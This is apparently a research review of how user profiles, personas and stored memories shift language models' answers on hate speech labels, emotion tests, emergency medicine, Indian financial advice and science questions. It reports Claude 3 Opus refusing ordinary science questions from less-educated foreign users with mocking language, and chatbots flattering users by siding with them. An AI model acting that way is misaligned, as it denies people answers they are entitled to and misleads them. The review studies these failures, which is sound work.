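Masud and colleagues also gave the models personas, with less encouraging results. When told to suppose it was a Black or Middle Eastern person, GPT-3.5 called 64% of posts hateful, compared with 56% as a White person and 43% as an irreligious person. Human annotators had called about 45% hateful by majority vote. The model's agreement with the majority label (κ) ranged from 0.48 to 0.61 depending on the persona, compared with 0.517 without one. Because Masud and colleagues didn't compare each persona with the labels of the group it represented, these figures show that personas change the model's verdicts, but not whether they bring them closer to that group's own.

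Another version of the prompt included a verdict, such as "A person of Asian ethnicity annotated the following statement as non-hateful". Flan-T5 then called at most 3% of posts hateful, whoever the annotator was. On a different collection of posts, the prompt included invented votes. Flan-T5 called 45% of these posts hateful when told that no annotators had labelled the post hateful, and 81% when told that all of them had. Other people's verdicts affected Flan-T5's answers much more than their identities did. A memory entry that records an opinion, such as "User thinks people are too easily offended", might therefore change a model's answer more than one that records a nationality, although these experiments did not test such an entry.

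### Judging as a member of the target group

People often recognise insults against their own group that outsiders miss. Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, tested whether a persona gives a model the same advantage. They took 1,200 statements from ToxiGen, about 200 on each of six groups. ToxiGen contains machine-written statements about minorities, both hateful and harmless, labelled by human annotators. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini judged the statements both as a member of the group concerned, such as a Muslim, and as an outsider, such as a Catholic.

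The short persona was one sentence, "You are" followed by the identity and "a data annotator". For the richer persona, the system picked keywords from the post, looked them up on Wikipedia and wrote a character to fit. For a post saying that people born abroad should not be allowed to live in the United States, it invented Mrs. Eleanor Ainsworth, a devout small-town Catholic who wants stricter border controls. The table gives Gemini's F1-macro.

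| Target of the post | No persona | Short, member | Short, outsider | Rich, member | Rich, outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.755 | 0.809 | 0.857 |
| Mexicans | 0.639 | 0.585 | 0.563 | 0.729 | 0.745 |
| Muslims | 0.715 | 0.648 | 0.635 | 0.637 | 0.579 |
| Jews | 0.656 | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.650 | 0.602 |
| LGBTQ people | 0.669 | 0.639 | 0.574 | 0.781 | 0.727 |
| Women | 0.756 | 0.681 | 0.623 | 0.822 | 0.731 |

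With short personas, members of the targeted group did better than outsiders for all six groups, as Gajewska and colleagues had predicted. But Gemini did better still with no persona. Of the hateful posts about women, it missed 46% with no persona, 60% when it played a woman and 69% when it played a man. In the figures from Gajewska and colleagues, the no-persona baseline falls between members and outsiders only once, for women with rich personas, although they write that it typically does.

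Gemini scored above its baseline for four groups when given a rich persona of a group member, but not for Muslims or Jews. It's doubtful that identity was the reason, because the rich prompt also adds background knowledge from Wikipedia, and the best judge of posts about Black people was a White character. Giving Gemini the same Wikipedia material without a character would show whether the material or the character helps. GPT-4.1-mini, which has no baseline in the published tables, did better as a member for four of the six groups, by at most 0.032.

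ToxiGen's labels don't come from the groups in question, so they can't show whether Gemini's Muslim persona judges as Muslims do. Yuan and colleagues compared personas with people, using personality instead of ethnicity. They asked 293 people at a university to judge 20 posts and give their Myers-Briggs type. Myers-Briggs is a popular questionnaire of limited scientific validity that sorts people into sixteen types. The share of posts judged to be hate speech ranged from slightly under half for a few types to 67.5% for the most severe type. With about 18 people per type, some of that spread must be due to chance.

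The models exaggerated these modest differences. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model played two types that differ in only one of four traits, its verdicts conflicted on 63% of about 20,600 posts. In one role, it leaned towards "hateful" on every post. In the survey, people of the "feeling" types tended to flag more posts than "thinking" types, but the models did the reverse, giving more weight to "hateful" when they played thinking types.

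### Who wrote the post

*Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested how cues about a speaker's identity affect the moderation labels that language models give to posts. Four models, three of them large, labelled posts with and without markers of five linguistic identities. The explicit marker was a phrase that named the speaker's identity, and the implicit marker was dialect features in the post itself. Dialect flipped more labels than the explicit phrase did. The share of flipped labels also differed between identities, and labels flipped less often with larger models.

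Malik and colleagues treat label flips as a sign of brittleness, and many probably are, but a flip can also be a correction. If a model learns that the speaker belongs to the group a slur refers to, it may be right to stop flagging a friendly use of the word. Putting a post into dialect also changes its wording, as translation does, so some labels may flip because the new version is harsher or harder for the model to understand. Rewriting the same posts in a different style of standard English would show how many labels flip from rewording alone.

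In *Testing LLMs' Sensitivity to Sociodemographics in Offensive Speech Detection*, Draetta, Lo and colleagues had five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters label real posts from the United States, some in AAVE, as offensive or not and explain each label. All five labeled too many posts offensive. Their explanations showed that they had trouble distinguishing insults from dialect, swearing, and slurs used ironically or reclaimed by the speaker. People who write in AAVE therefore face a greater risk of having harmless posts removed.

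### One label or several

Whether a changed verdict counts as an error depends on whether a post has one correct label. Piot and colleagues assume it does when they score every answer against a fixed label. There are good practical reasons to assume this, since a platform usually has to leave a post up or take it down for everyone, and people who post need to know the rule in advance. If the verdict depended on the reader, a post that attacks women could count as hate speech when a woman reports it and as harmless when a man does.

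The opposing view, called perspectivism, treats disagreement between annotators as information rather than noise. Draetta and colleagues follow it and keep every annotator's label instead of merging them. In the dataset they used, a typical post had six annotators: two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black participants. If both Black participants find a post offensive and the other four do not, a majority vote labels it harmless. A model trained on that supposedly neutral label gets only the majority's view and no trace of the objection. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues surveyed 75 hate speech datasets and found that the English ones heavily overrepresent posts from the United States and the United Kingdom, and that their makers generally don't record where the annotators come from.

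Some of this disagreement is about facts. A British annotator and a Pakistani one could apply the same definition to the post about the cricket and still label it differently, because each assumes it was written in their own country. Telling both of them where the speaker lives could settle it, and a defender of the single label can consistently accept that. The two sides still disagree about cases where everyone knows the facts but some communities find the words more hurtful than others do. In those cases, using a single label requires deciding whose judgement counts.

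Perspectivism justifies letting a chatbot's judgment of a post vary with the user's profile only when the user asks how people in their group would judge it. Even then, the answer is useful only if it matches what those people think.

### Personas compared with real groups

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 open models on texts that annotators of known gender, age, race and education had rated on five-point scales, including 1,500 Reddit comments that 251 people had rated for offensiveness. Each model judged a text once without a profile and once from the perspective of a given group. The paper then compared the probabilities the model gave to the five ratings with the ratings given by the group's own members.

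They compared whole distributions because averages can hide disagreement. Four men and four women rated one comment about politicians who restrict women's rights. Two men chose 2 and two chose 3, while two women chose 1, one chose 3 and one chose 5. Both groups average 2.5, although the women were deeply divided and the men were not. The researchers' similarity score is

s = 1 − (cost of turning one distribution into the other) / 4

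where the cost is the share of ratings moved, multiplied by the number of steps. To get from the men's ratings to the women's, half of the ratings move one step, from 2 to 1, and a quarter move two steps, from 3 to 5. The cost is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so s = 0.75.

Without a profile, most models matched White annotators better than Black or Asian ones, and all matched college graduates better than people with only a high-school education, so the no-cue baseline is not neutral. Adding a profile made the match worse for several groups in models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are. On offensiveness, s fell by 0.074 for Black annotators and by 0.087 for Black women. The 0.074 drop is equivalent to moving about 30% of the probability one step further from the group's real ratings. Profiles helped larger models no more than small ones.

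A fall in s doesn't by itself prove that a model is stereotyping. If a model already rates comments as too offensive, raising its ratings by exactly the right amount for Black annotators would still take them further from those annotators' ratings. The size of the shifts is more informative, and the table shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far each group's offensiveness ratings were from the average annotator's and how far the profile moved the instruction-trained models' ratings.

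| Group | Real difference | Shift caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

For Black and White annotators, the models moved in the right direction but about 1.5 times as far as they should have. For women, they produced a difference that hardly exists among the annotators. Base models, which have had no instruction training, moved closer to every group when given a profile. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that instruction training is a likely source of the unequal effect. All the texts were in English, and offensive comments are not always hate speech, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

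Other comparisons also suggest that personas are poor stand-ins for people. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* reports that models with personas show biases that differ significantly from those of human annotators. In Draetta and colleagues' experiment, adding the annotator's gender, race and politics to the prompt barely changed the labels and brought no consistent improvement. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) covers larger models, including the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, and finds that they tend to rate posts as more hateful than human annotators do. With GPT-OSS and a Mistral model, a right-wing persona came much closer to the human labels than a left-wing one. Both personas were compared with the same labels, so the most likely reason is that the right-wing persona was more lenient, which happened to offset the models' severity.

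### When identity information helps

An annotator's identity may still help predict a label, despite these failures. *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (Cai and Zafarani, 2026) compares several ways of using it. The paper reports AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen hateful example above a harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. Adding the annotator's demographics to the prompts of three older open models lowered AUC in five of six comparisons. Llama 2's AUC on offensive comments, for example, fell from 60.7% to 53.8%.

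Models trained on real annotators' labels did better, especially when most of the training posts were clear and the test posts were disputed. In one such test, adding the annotators' demographics to the text raised AUC from 64.7% to 66.0%. When Cai and Zafarani shuffled the demographics among the annotators, AUC was 64.5%, so the small gain came from real links between groups and labels.

They then built a classifier that uses demographics mainly when it is unsure about the text:

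final score = text score + α × demographic adjustment

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u − τ)/T))

Here u is the classifier's uncertainty from 0 to 1, τ is the level at which the adjustment reaches half strength, and T sets how gradually the adjustment grows as u rises. If τ is 0.5 and T is 0.1, a fairly clear post with u = 0.2 gets about 5% of the adjustment and a doubtful one with u = 0.8 gets about 95%. With one text model, this method raised AUC from 71.6% to 75.7% on offensive comments, but only from 87.1% to 87.4% on a larger hate speech collection.

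Each view of the correct label fits some of these posts. On clear posts, a single label loses little, and an identity cue mostly adds noise. On disputed posts, groups do differ, but a model has to learn those differences from labels given by the groups' own members. A British platform that wants to know how British Pakistanis read the post about the cricket should therefore ask some of them. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) proposes a way to do this with fewer people. It uses a sample of human labels to correct the model's estimate for each group, and takes more of the sample from the groups that the model represents worst. The paper acknowledges that these groups are often already marginalised, and that their members would have to do more of the work of reading abuse.

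## How a user profile changes judgements about emotions, health, money and facts

It is easier to tell whether a changed answer is wrong on a test with an answer key than in judgements of hate speech, where people disagree about which posts are hateful. *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding, 42 short scenarios that psychologists developed to measure how well people recognise emotions. In one of them, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he is getting a promotion, and the test-taker chooses whether he is most likely to feel pride, relief, joy, hope or guilt. The correct answer is joy. The person asking is not part of the story, so nothing a chatbot remembers about them should change that answer.

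### Two lives for the same person

Fang and colleagues took 30 characters from Persona Hub, a collection of ready-made personas, and wrote an advantaged and a disadvantaged version of each. The advantaged version of one character, a historian, is a white man with an endowed chair at an Ivy League university, parents who taught at Stanford, and a Georgian townhouse with a library of first editions. The disadvantaged version is a Black woman who teaches at three community colleges and sells blood plasma to pay for library loans. The researchers put one profile at a time into the system prompt of 15 models and asked the test questions with randomness switched off.

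These profiles are much more detailed than the one-line entries in ChatGPT's saved memories. The two versions also differ in race, gender, finances and career at once, so nobody can trace a difference in results to a single attribute.

A user's background might still affect the right answer to some questions, so Fang and colleagues asked crowdworkers to identify those questions. The workers first answered a question without seeing a profile, and only those who got it right continued. They then saw an advantaged and a disadvantaged profile and judged whether two people with those backgrounds, both trying to be correct, would choose different answers. The researchers dropped the nine questions for which at least 20% of the judgements were yes, leaving 33.

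Disadvantaged profiles lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by 10.8 percentage points across all 42 questions, but by only 2.8 points across the 33 left after the removal. Most of its apparent errors were therefore on the removed questions, where a different answer might be defensible. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the loss grew from 11.0 points to 13.5 after the removal.

Besides accuracy, Fang and colleagues measured the flip rate, the share of answers that change when a profile is added. Suppose a model gets 30 of the 33 questions right without a profile. With a profile, it changes seven answers: five from right to wrong, one from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another. Its accuracy falls from 91% to 79%, a loss of four questions, but its flip rate is 7/33, or 21%. The flip rate counts every change, including those that cancel out in the accuracy figure, but it doesn't distinguish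 new mistakes from corrections. Disadvantaged profiles produced higher flip rates than advantaged ones.

### The cost of having any profile

The table gives accuracy for ten of the 15 models. "Average change" compares the mean of the two profile scores with the score without a profile. A positive gap means the model did better with advantaged profiles. One question is worth about 3 points.

| Model | No profile | Advantaged | Disadvantaged | Average change | Gap |
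|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.91% | 80.10% | 77.37% | −12.2 | 2.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.85% | 83.33% | 82.03% | −2.2 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.85% | 81.62% | 76.57% | −5.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.85% | 64.91% | 62.24% | −21.3 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 78.79% | 64.42% | 62.31% | −15.4 | 2.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.55% | 75.96% | 70.81% | −5.2 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 72.73% | 74.81% | 75.58% | +2.5 | −0.8 |
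| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.64% | 69.92% | 69.49% | +6.1 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.64% | 58.69% | 65.56% | −1.5 | −6.9 |
| Phi-4-mini | 54.55% | 54.08% | 54.23% | −0.4 | −0.2 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 30 questions right without a profile, and averaged about 26.4 with an advantaged profile and 25.5 with a disadvantaged one. For this model and the two older Llama models, having any profile affected the score far more than whether the profile was advantaged or disadvantaged. For DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4, the two effects were about equal. Qwen2.5 had the largest gap in the table between the two types of profile, and scored higher with disadvantaged ones.

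Accuracy changed significantly with both kinds of profile in 11 of the 15 models, and it fell in ten of those. Some of these changes are tiny. Phi-4-mini is one of the 11, but its score fell by only about an eighth of a question. Claude 3.5 Haiku's inclusion is doubtful because its published baseline of 69.05% equals 29 right answers out of 42, a score that is impossible on 33 questions.

GPT-OSS 20B was the only model to improve significantly with both kinds of profile, answering about two more questions correctly with each. Two other models classified each model's errors, and people settled disagreements. They blamed distraction by the profile for 71% of DeepSeek-R1's errors with disadvantaged profiles and 93% with advantaged ones, but for less than 4% of GPT-OSS's errors. One of the two judges was a larger GPT-OSS model, which may have been less likely to classify reasoning like its own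 as distracted. Ignoring the profile would explain why GPT-OSS didn't get worse, but not why it improved.

Much of the loss in accuracy may have little to do with social class. In a separate test, Fang and colleagues replaced the profile before each question with unrelated text. Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy was 67% to 68% after a profile, but 53% after a long reading exercise it was told to ignore and 44% after a stranger's conversation. GPT-OSS, which had improved with profiles, fell to between 41% and 44% with the unrelated text. Some of this text was much longer than a profile, so the comparison isn't exact, but it shows that irrelevant text can easily make these models less accurate.

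Distraction in general can't explain the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged profiles, because both add text. Fang and colleagues also tested whether the profiles' tone, readability or length explained the gap in three models, and found no sign that they did. Adding a short fact, such as an income bracket, a disability or the line "I dropped out of high school", to ten profiles made no significant difference in three models, including Llama 4. Ten profiles may be too few to reveal a gap of a few points, but a single line in memory may well have less effect than a detailed life story.

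Memory systems that look up only relevant facts might still have this problem. When the researchers gave the models only the three profile sentences that best matched each question, the gap on the full test shrank from 6.7 to 3.7 points for Llama 4 and from 4.8 to 4.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Eighty-one combinations and a different kind of question

Fang and colleagues built 81 simpler profiles, one for each combination of three age bands, three genders, three religious categories and three racial groups. They then used a regression to estimate each attribute's separate effect.

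No group got less accurate answers from every model. Mistral Large was about 6 percentage points less accurate for Muslim users than for Christian users, the largest effect for any religion. Users over 65 got more accurate answers than middle-aged users from Mistral Large, but less accurate ones from a small DeepSeek model. Non-binary users got slightly more accurate answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and slightly less accurate ones from Qwen3 4B.

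The researchers also asked for advice, using scenarios from a related test of how people manage emotions. In the original test, test-takers choose what a character should do, but the researchers rewrote the scenarios so that the user asks about their own life. They scored each answer from 1 to 4 according to experts' rankings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's advice to women scored lower than its advice to men, with an estimated effect of −0.10, which shrank to −0.04 when the model reasoned before answering. It is unclear from the paper whether these figures are fractions of a point or of a probability.

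The rewriting also weakens the claim that only one answer can be right. The best advice about confronting a manager may depend on whether the person can afford to lose the job. The crowdworkers had judged questions about a third person, so their judgements don't show that the best advice is the same for every user. The results for Kevin and the other characters are better evidence of error.

All 15 models date from 2024 and 2025. While preparing data to train small models to ignore profiles, Fang and colleagues noticed that GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 answered general questions correctly even with an irrelevant profile in the context. They give no figures and did not test these models on emotions, but their observation suggests that newer models may be less easily distracted by irrelevant profiles.

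### Emergency patients with different labels

In a medical setting, the user may be a doctor asking about a patient. When people ask a chatbot about their own symptoms, they are both the user and the patient, so a stored profile works much like a label in a medical record.

Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 emergency cases, each with an age, symptoms, history, examination findings and vital signs. Two doctors reviewed 200 of them and asked for changes in fewer than 5%. Nine other models then judged every case without a social label and with each of 23 labels, such as Black, homeless, bisexual or high-income. For each version, the models decided whether the case was urgent, what tests to run, whether to admit the patient, and whether to assess the patient's mental health.

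Labels such as "homeless" changed the answers to the mental health question most. All nine models recommended mental health assessments significantly more often for some groups, and GPT-4o was 73% more likely to recommend one for a homeless patient than for the same patient without a label. Labels had the next largest effect on treatment, then on tests, and the smallest on triage, the decision about urgency. Only two models showed significant differences in triage, of about 3%. Across all models, the urgency score rose by just 0.015 to 0.018, on a scale from 0 to 1, for Black, homeless, Native American and transgender patients.

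The final version, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, is larger. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, it covers 1,000 cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and more than 1.7 million recommendations from nine models. AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI* reports that half of the cases were real and half synthetic. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and no further tests more often for low-income ones. They were also more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients.

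The published study also compares the models' answers with a clinical reference to find out which are wrong. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, a summary by a University of California diagnosis team, reports that the differences did not match what doctors would recommend. For some LGBTQIA+ labels, the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as clinically indicated, according to the trade publication TechTarget.

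The label could affect the right answer in some cases but not others. Income has no bearing on whether a patient needs a scan, though it may affect what the patient can pay for. A doctor might reasonably keep a homeless patient in hospital after treating an injury that someone else could nurse at home, so part of the difference in admissions could be warranted. Mental illness is more common in some of the labelled groups, which could justify a somewhat lower threshold for assessing their members, but a six- or sevenfold excess over the clinical reference is much harder to defend.

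Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, applied a similar design to a single complaint. They wrote 100 emergency cases from established diagnostic guidelines and varied the amount of clinical detail and 33 patient descriptors. Across 12 models and about two million responses, the descriptors again influenced the recommendations.

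### The same question after different conversations

An answer can change even when the user states none of these attributes. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) placed each of the 8,011 conversations in the PRISM collection before questions on medicine, law, government benefits, salaries and politically charged facts. They compared the answers that Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (32 billion) gave after conversations with people from different groups.

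The researchers chose questions whose answers should not depend on the user. A doctor checked the medical questions, such as whether to see a doctor after two days of headache. The legal questions named the user's city, the benefits questions included everything that determines eligibility, and the salary questions described the job and the applicant's experience. The factual questions covered subjects such as climate change and gun control.

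Kearney and colleagues distinguish sensitivity from bias. Sensitivity is the share of questions on which a model's answers differ significantly between two groups. Bias is a consistent difference in one direction across all the questions on a subject. If a model tells Black users to see a doctor 6 percentage points more often than White users for a fever, and 6 percentage points less often for a headache, it is sensitive on both questions but has no bias overall.

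Sensitivity was high. Both models changed their answers between Black and White users, and between women and men, on a large share of the questions, in some subjects on more than half. The biases were much smaller. For gender and ethnicity, most of them lie within about 0.1 of zero in log-odds, the unit of the researchers' regression. A shift of 0.1 turns a 50% chance of "yes" into

1 / (1 + e^(−0.1)) ≈ 52.5%

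and has even less effect when the model is already fairly sure. The largest average difference in recommended salary was just over $400.

Some of the biases still run in a troubling direction. Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they qualified for benefits, and less likely to advise older people to see a doctor. If age should affect advice about a fever or a headache at all, it should probably make a model more cautious with an older person.

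For medicine and law, the researchers chose the versions of questions that each model was least certain about, so sensitivity on ordinary questions is probably lower. Most of the Black participants lived in Africa, so the effects of race and region are hard to separate. The conversations differed in subject as well as style, and some users may have stated their identity outright. Neplenbroek and colleagues later found that the subject of a conversation can change advice far more than the user's group does, so the phrase "the way you talk" in the title probably overstates the effect of style.

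### Imaginary savings in India

In *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, Mahajan (2026) asked GPT-4o for financial advice on behalf of invented Indian users. The request stayed the same while the profiles varied by gender, age, education, employment and place of residence, and some also named a caste group or one of 777 districts. GPT-4o gave advice and estimated the user's wealth, monthly income and savings before and after following the advice. The dataset contains 31,734 answers.

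The profiles did not include how much money the user had, so GPT-4o had to invent the starting figures as well as the results. The table shows its estimates of total resources, in thousands of rupees, for profiles without a caste or district.

| | Women, mean | Men, mean | Women, median | Men, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advice | 165.4 | 264.7 | 25 | 27 |
| After the advice | 263.6 | 386.9 | 100 | 120 |

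On average, men started with 60% more than women and ended with 47% more. About four fifths of the final gap, 99,300 of 123,300 rupees, existed before GPT-4o gave any advice. Women gained more relative to their starting point, 59% compared with 46% for men.

Men's median estimated wealth was 8% higher than women's before the advice and 20% higher after it, a much smaller gap than in the means. Large estimates for some older users pull the means up. The estimated wealth of 70-year-olds averaged about 700,000 rupees, compared with 14,000 for 25-year-olds, and the gender gap grew with age.

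Mahajan reports that naming a district almost removes the gender gap, reducing it from 47% to 8% after the advice. Age could explain much of that drop, because the district profiles apparently include only young adults, and GPT-4o assumes they have little wealth whatever their gender. The median gap fell much less, from 20% to 15%. Comparing 25-year-olds with and without a district would show the effect of the district itself.

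Naming a caste did not remove the gender gap, and it added differences between caste categories. GPT-4o projected 72,600 rupees less for members of the Other Backward Classes than for people in the General category, about 114,000 less for the Scheduled Castes and 113,000 less for the Scheduled Tribes. All three are official Indian categories for groups that have faced disadvantage. When the profile named no caste, GPT-4o's estimates were close to those for the relatively privileged General category.

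GPT-4o's figures may be reasonable as guesses about a population. Men, city-dwellers and members of the General category do have more money on average in India, and the model's estimates for different places track real economic indicators, with correlations above 0.8 for the output per person of Indian states. But the right advice for one user depends on what that user has. An accurate average doesn't help a wealthy woman who receives advice meant for someone with no savings, and the model could have asked about her finances.

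The wording differed too. In another model's comparison of the paired answers, men more often got advice on investing and starting a business, and women on cautious saving, community groups and basic financial literacy. Mahajan also reports that paired answers shared little vocabulary, with an average similarity of 0.44 on a scale where 1 means identical word use. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers to the same man would be. Simple keyword counts showed almost no difference in the topics covered.

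### Science questions from a small village

Factual questions are the clearest test of unwarranted differences, because the correct answer doesn't depend on who is asking. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user biographies before 1,000 multiple-choice questions from SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and 817 from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The biographies differed in country, education and command of English. One user is a neuroscientist from Boston. Another, Alexei, says in broken English that he is from a Russian village and likes fishing and repairing old cars.

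In one experiment, the biographies had the same hobbies and nearly the same language, and differed only in country and education. The table gives the percentage of SciQ questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | No biography | US, more educated | Iran, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
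| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |

GPT-4's accuracy barely changed. Llama was less accurate with every biography, and did almost as badly for the educated American as for the less educated Iranian, so most of its loss came from having any biography at all. Claude's accuracy was close to its usual level for three of the users but fell 26 points for the fourth.

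Testing one attribute at a time can be misleading, as Claude's result shows. Its accuracy was 0.7 points higher for educated Iranians than for educated Americans, and 2.4 points lower for less educated Americans than for educated ones. If these effects simply added up, its accuracy for less educated Iranians would be 92.4%, but it was 69.3%. The two cues together had many times the effect of their separate effects added up, whereas in the film recommendations that Yan and colleagues studied, the combined effect was usually smaller than the sum.

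The size of the drop also depended on the biography. With another set of biographies, Claude scored about 80% for less educated Iranian users, and GPT-4 lost 2 to 3 points for less educated users from every country. Claude still scored lowest for less educated foreigners with both sets.

Claude missed some questions because it refused to answer them. Across all the experiments, it declined to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when no biography was given and about 3% for less educated Americans. Asked on which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, it told a less educated foreign user that the question had nothing to do with his interests, such as fishing and folk music. It answered the same question correctly for other users. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in 44% of those to less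 educated users and in fewer than 1% of those to more educated users.

Other failures look like confusion about who was speaking. Claude began one answer about investment by stating that it was speaking simple, broken English, then wrote that "in my village" people do not worry about such complicated matters. It had apparently treated the biography as a role to play, and a villager with little schooling might well not know what an amniotic egg is. The prompt made this mistake easier because it joined a first-person biography directly to a question, with no explanation of what the biography was for. A memory note that begins with "The user" should cause less of this confusion, although some models in the tests by Neumann and colleagues adopted the user's identity even with such notes.

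The three models date from 2023 and 2024, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their invented biographies may exaggerate the effect by caricaturing people. The experiment therefore shows that a model can give most users a correct answer and fail to give it to someone else, but not how often a current chatbot fails a real user from Iran.

### Which questions move most

These studies used different models, profiles and units, so a loss of accuracy can't be ranked directly against a gap in rupees. Comparisons within a study are safer. In the emergency cases, the label affected judgements of urgency least and mental health assessments most. Vital signs and symptoms largely determine whether a patient needs immediate care, while a referral for a mental health assessment depends more on judgement.

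The two studies of money fit this pattern. Kearney and colleagues told the models the job, its location and the applicant's experience, and salaries differed by at most about $400, well under 1% of a typical professional salary in the United States. Mahajan left the user's wealth blank, and GPT-4o's average estimate differed by 60% between men and women. When a question leaves out relevant details, a model has more room to fill them in from a stereotype. How directly a prompt states the demographic attribute also matters, since Weeber and colleagues found an age gap of thousands of dollars in salary questions that already gave the user's experience.

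Factual questions leave the least room for a user profile to change the answer, and GPT-4's answers to the science questions hardly changed. But for the less educated Iranian user, Claude 3 Opus's accuracy fell by 12 points on questions about common misconceptions and by 26 on science exams, even though it normally scored higher on the science questions. A model's knowledge of a subject makes little difference if it starts answering as the user would, or as if the user could not follow the answer.

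Emotional questions fall somewhere in between. Joy is the best answer for what Kevin feels, but pride and relief are plausible enough that a slight influence from the user profile can change the model's choice. Hate speech judgements probably resemble the mental health referrals, because a post's wording is often ambiguous and the model has to infer what it means without information about who wrote it or for whom.

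## What tests on real ChatGPT use have found

In nearly all of the experiments so far, researchers bypassed the chatbot. They either ran an open model themselves or used a commercial one through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send text to a model and receive its answer. ChatGPT's answers come from the model together with everything OpenAI has built around it, and persona prompts imitate only the memory part of that.

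### The model and the product

An API request normally contains only what the researcher puts in it. In ChatGPT, OpenAI adds a system prompt, tools such as web search, stored memories and account details, and may also choose which version of the model answers. Turning memory off removes only part of this. According to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), models can often still access the user's full name, approximate location and usage data.

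In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the API and through the website, and ran each question five times. Across nine tests, accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points lower on the website, and the answers varied more from one run to the next. The researchers switched off memory, and tools where they could, so these differences have little to do with stored facts about a user.

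The gap was much larger on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Each item described the same personal dispute in two versions, with right and wrong reversed. Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with the writer in both versions 28 points more often on the website than through the API. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored better than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% against 91.5%) but worse on the website (90.8% against 93.9%). A developer who used the API scores to pick the less biased model would therefore have picked the one that did worse on the website. However, the test had only 200 questions, so the gap on the website amounts to about six of them.

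Wang, Baumann and colleagues tested whether hidden system prompts explain the gap between website and API answers by adding publicly circulated versions of these prompts to their API requests. The average absolute gap shrank only from 6.5 to 6.4 points, though those versions may have been incomplete or out of date. Companies also don't reveal exactly which model answers on the website, so part of the gap may come from a different model rather than from anything added to the model.

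*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) used 56 long conversations to test whether two ChatGPT models would encourage delusions and conspiracy theories. The API and the chat product behaved very differently, and one model's behaviour through the API reversed completely within two months. Researchers therefore can't measure the gap between the two once and correct for it afterwards. An API test can show that a cue can change a model's answers, but researchers have to test ChatGPT itself to measure the size of the effect there.

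### Replaying real requests under other names

Unlike outside researchers, OpenAI has access to ChatGPT users' conversations. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) used them in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, the first large fairness test on real conversations. "First-person" fairness means fair treatment of the person using the chatbot, as opposed to people the chatbot might be asked to judge, such as job applicants or borrowers.

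The team removed personal information from 1.1 million English requests that paying ChatGPT subscribers wrote in late 2023 and early January 2024. Six OpenAI models then answered requests again as if the user had a different stored name. The names suggested a gender (female or male) and a race or ethnicity (Asian, Black, Hispanic or White). The researchers chose to vary names because ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats at the time. They replayed only the first message of each chat because a different first answer might have changed what the user wrote next.

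The researchers also sorted about a third of the requests into 66 common tasks in nine domains, such as writing a story or creating a CV, so that the overall average would not hide a problem confined to one task. Whether the name was in memory or in custom instructions made little difference to the measured gender bias, with a correlation of 0.97 between the two sets of results.

The study falls between a persona prompt and a test of real accounts, because it used real people's requests but gave the model no information about those people except an invented name.

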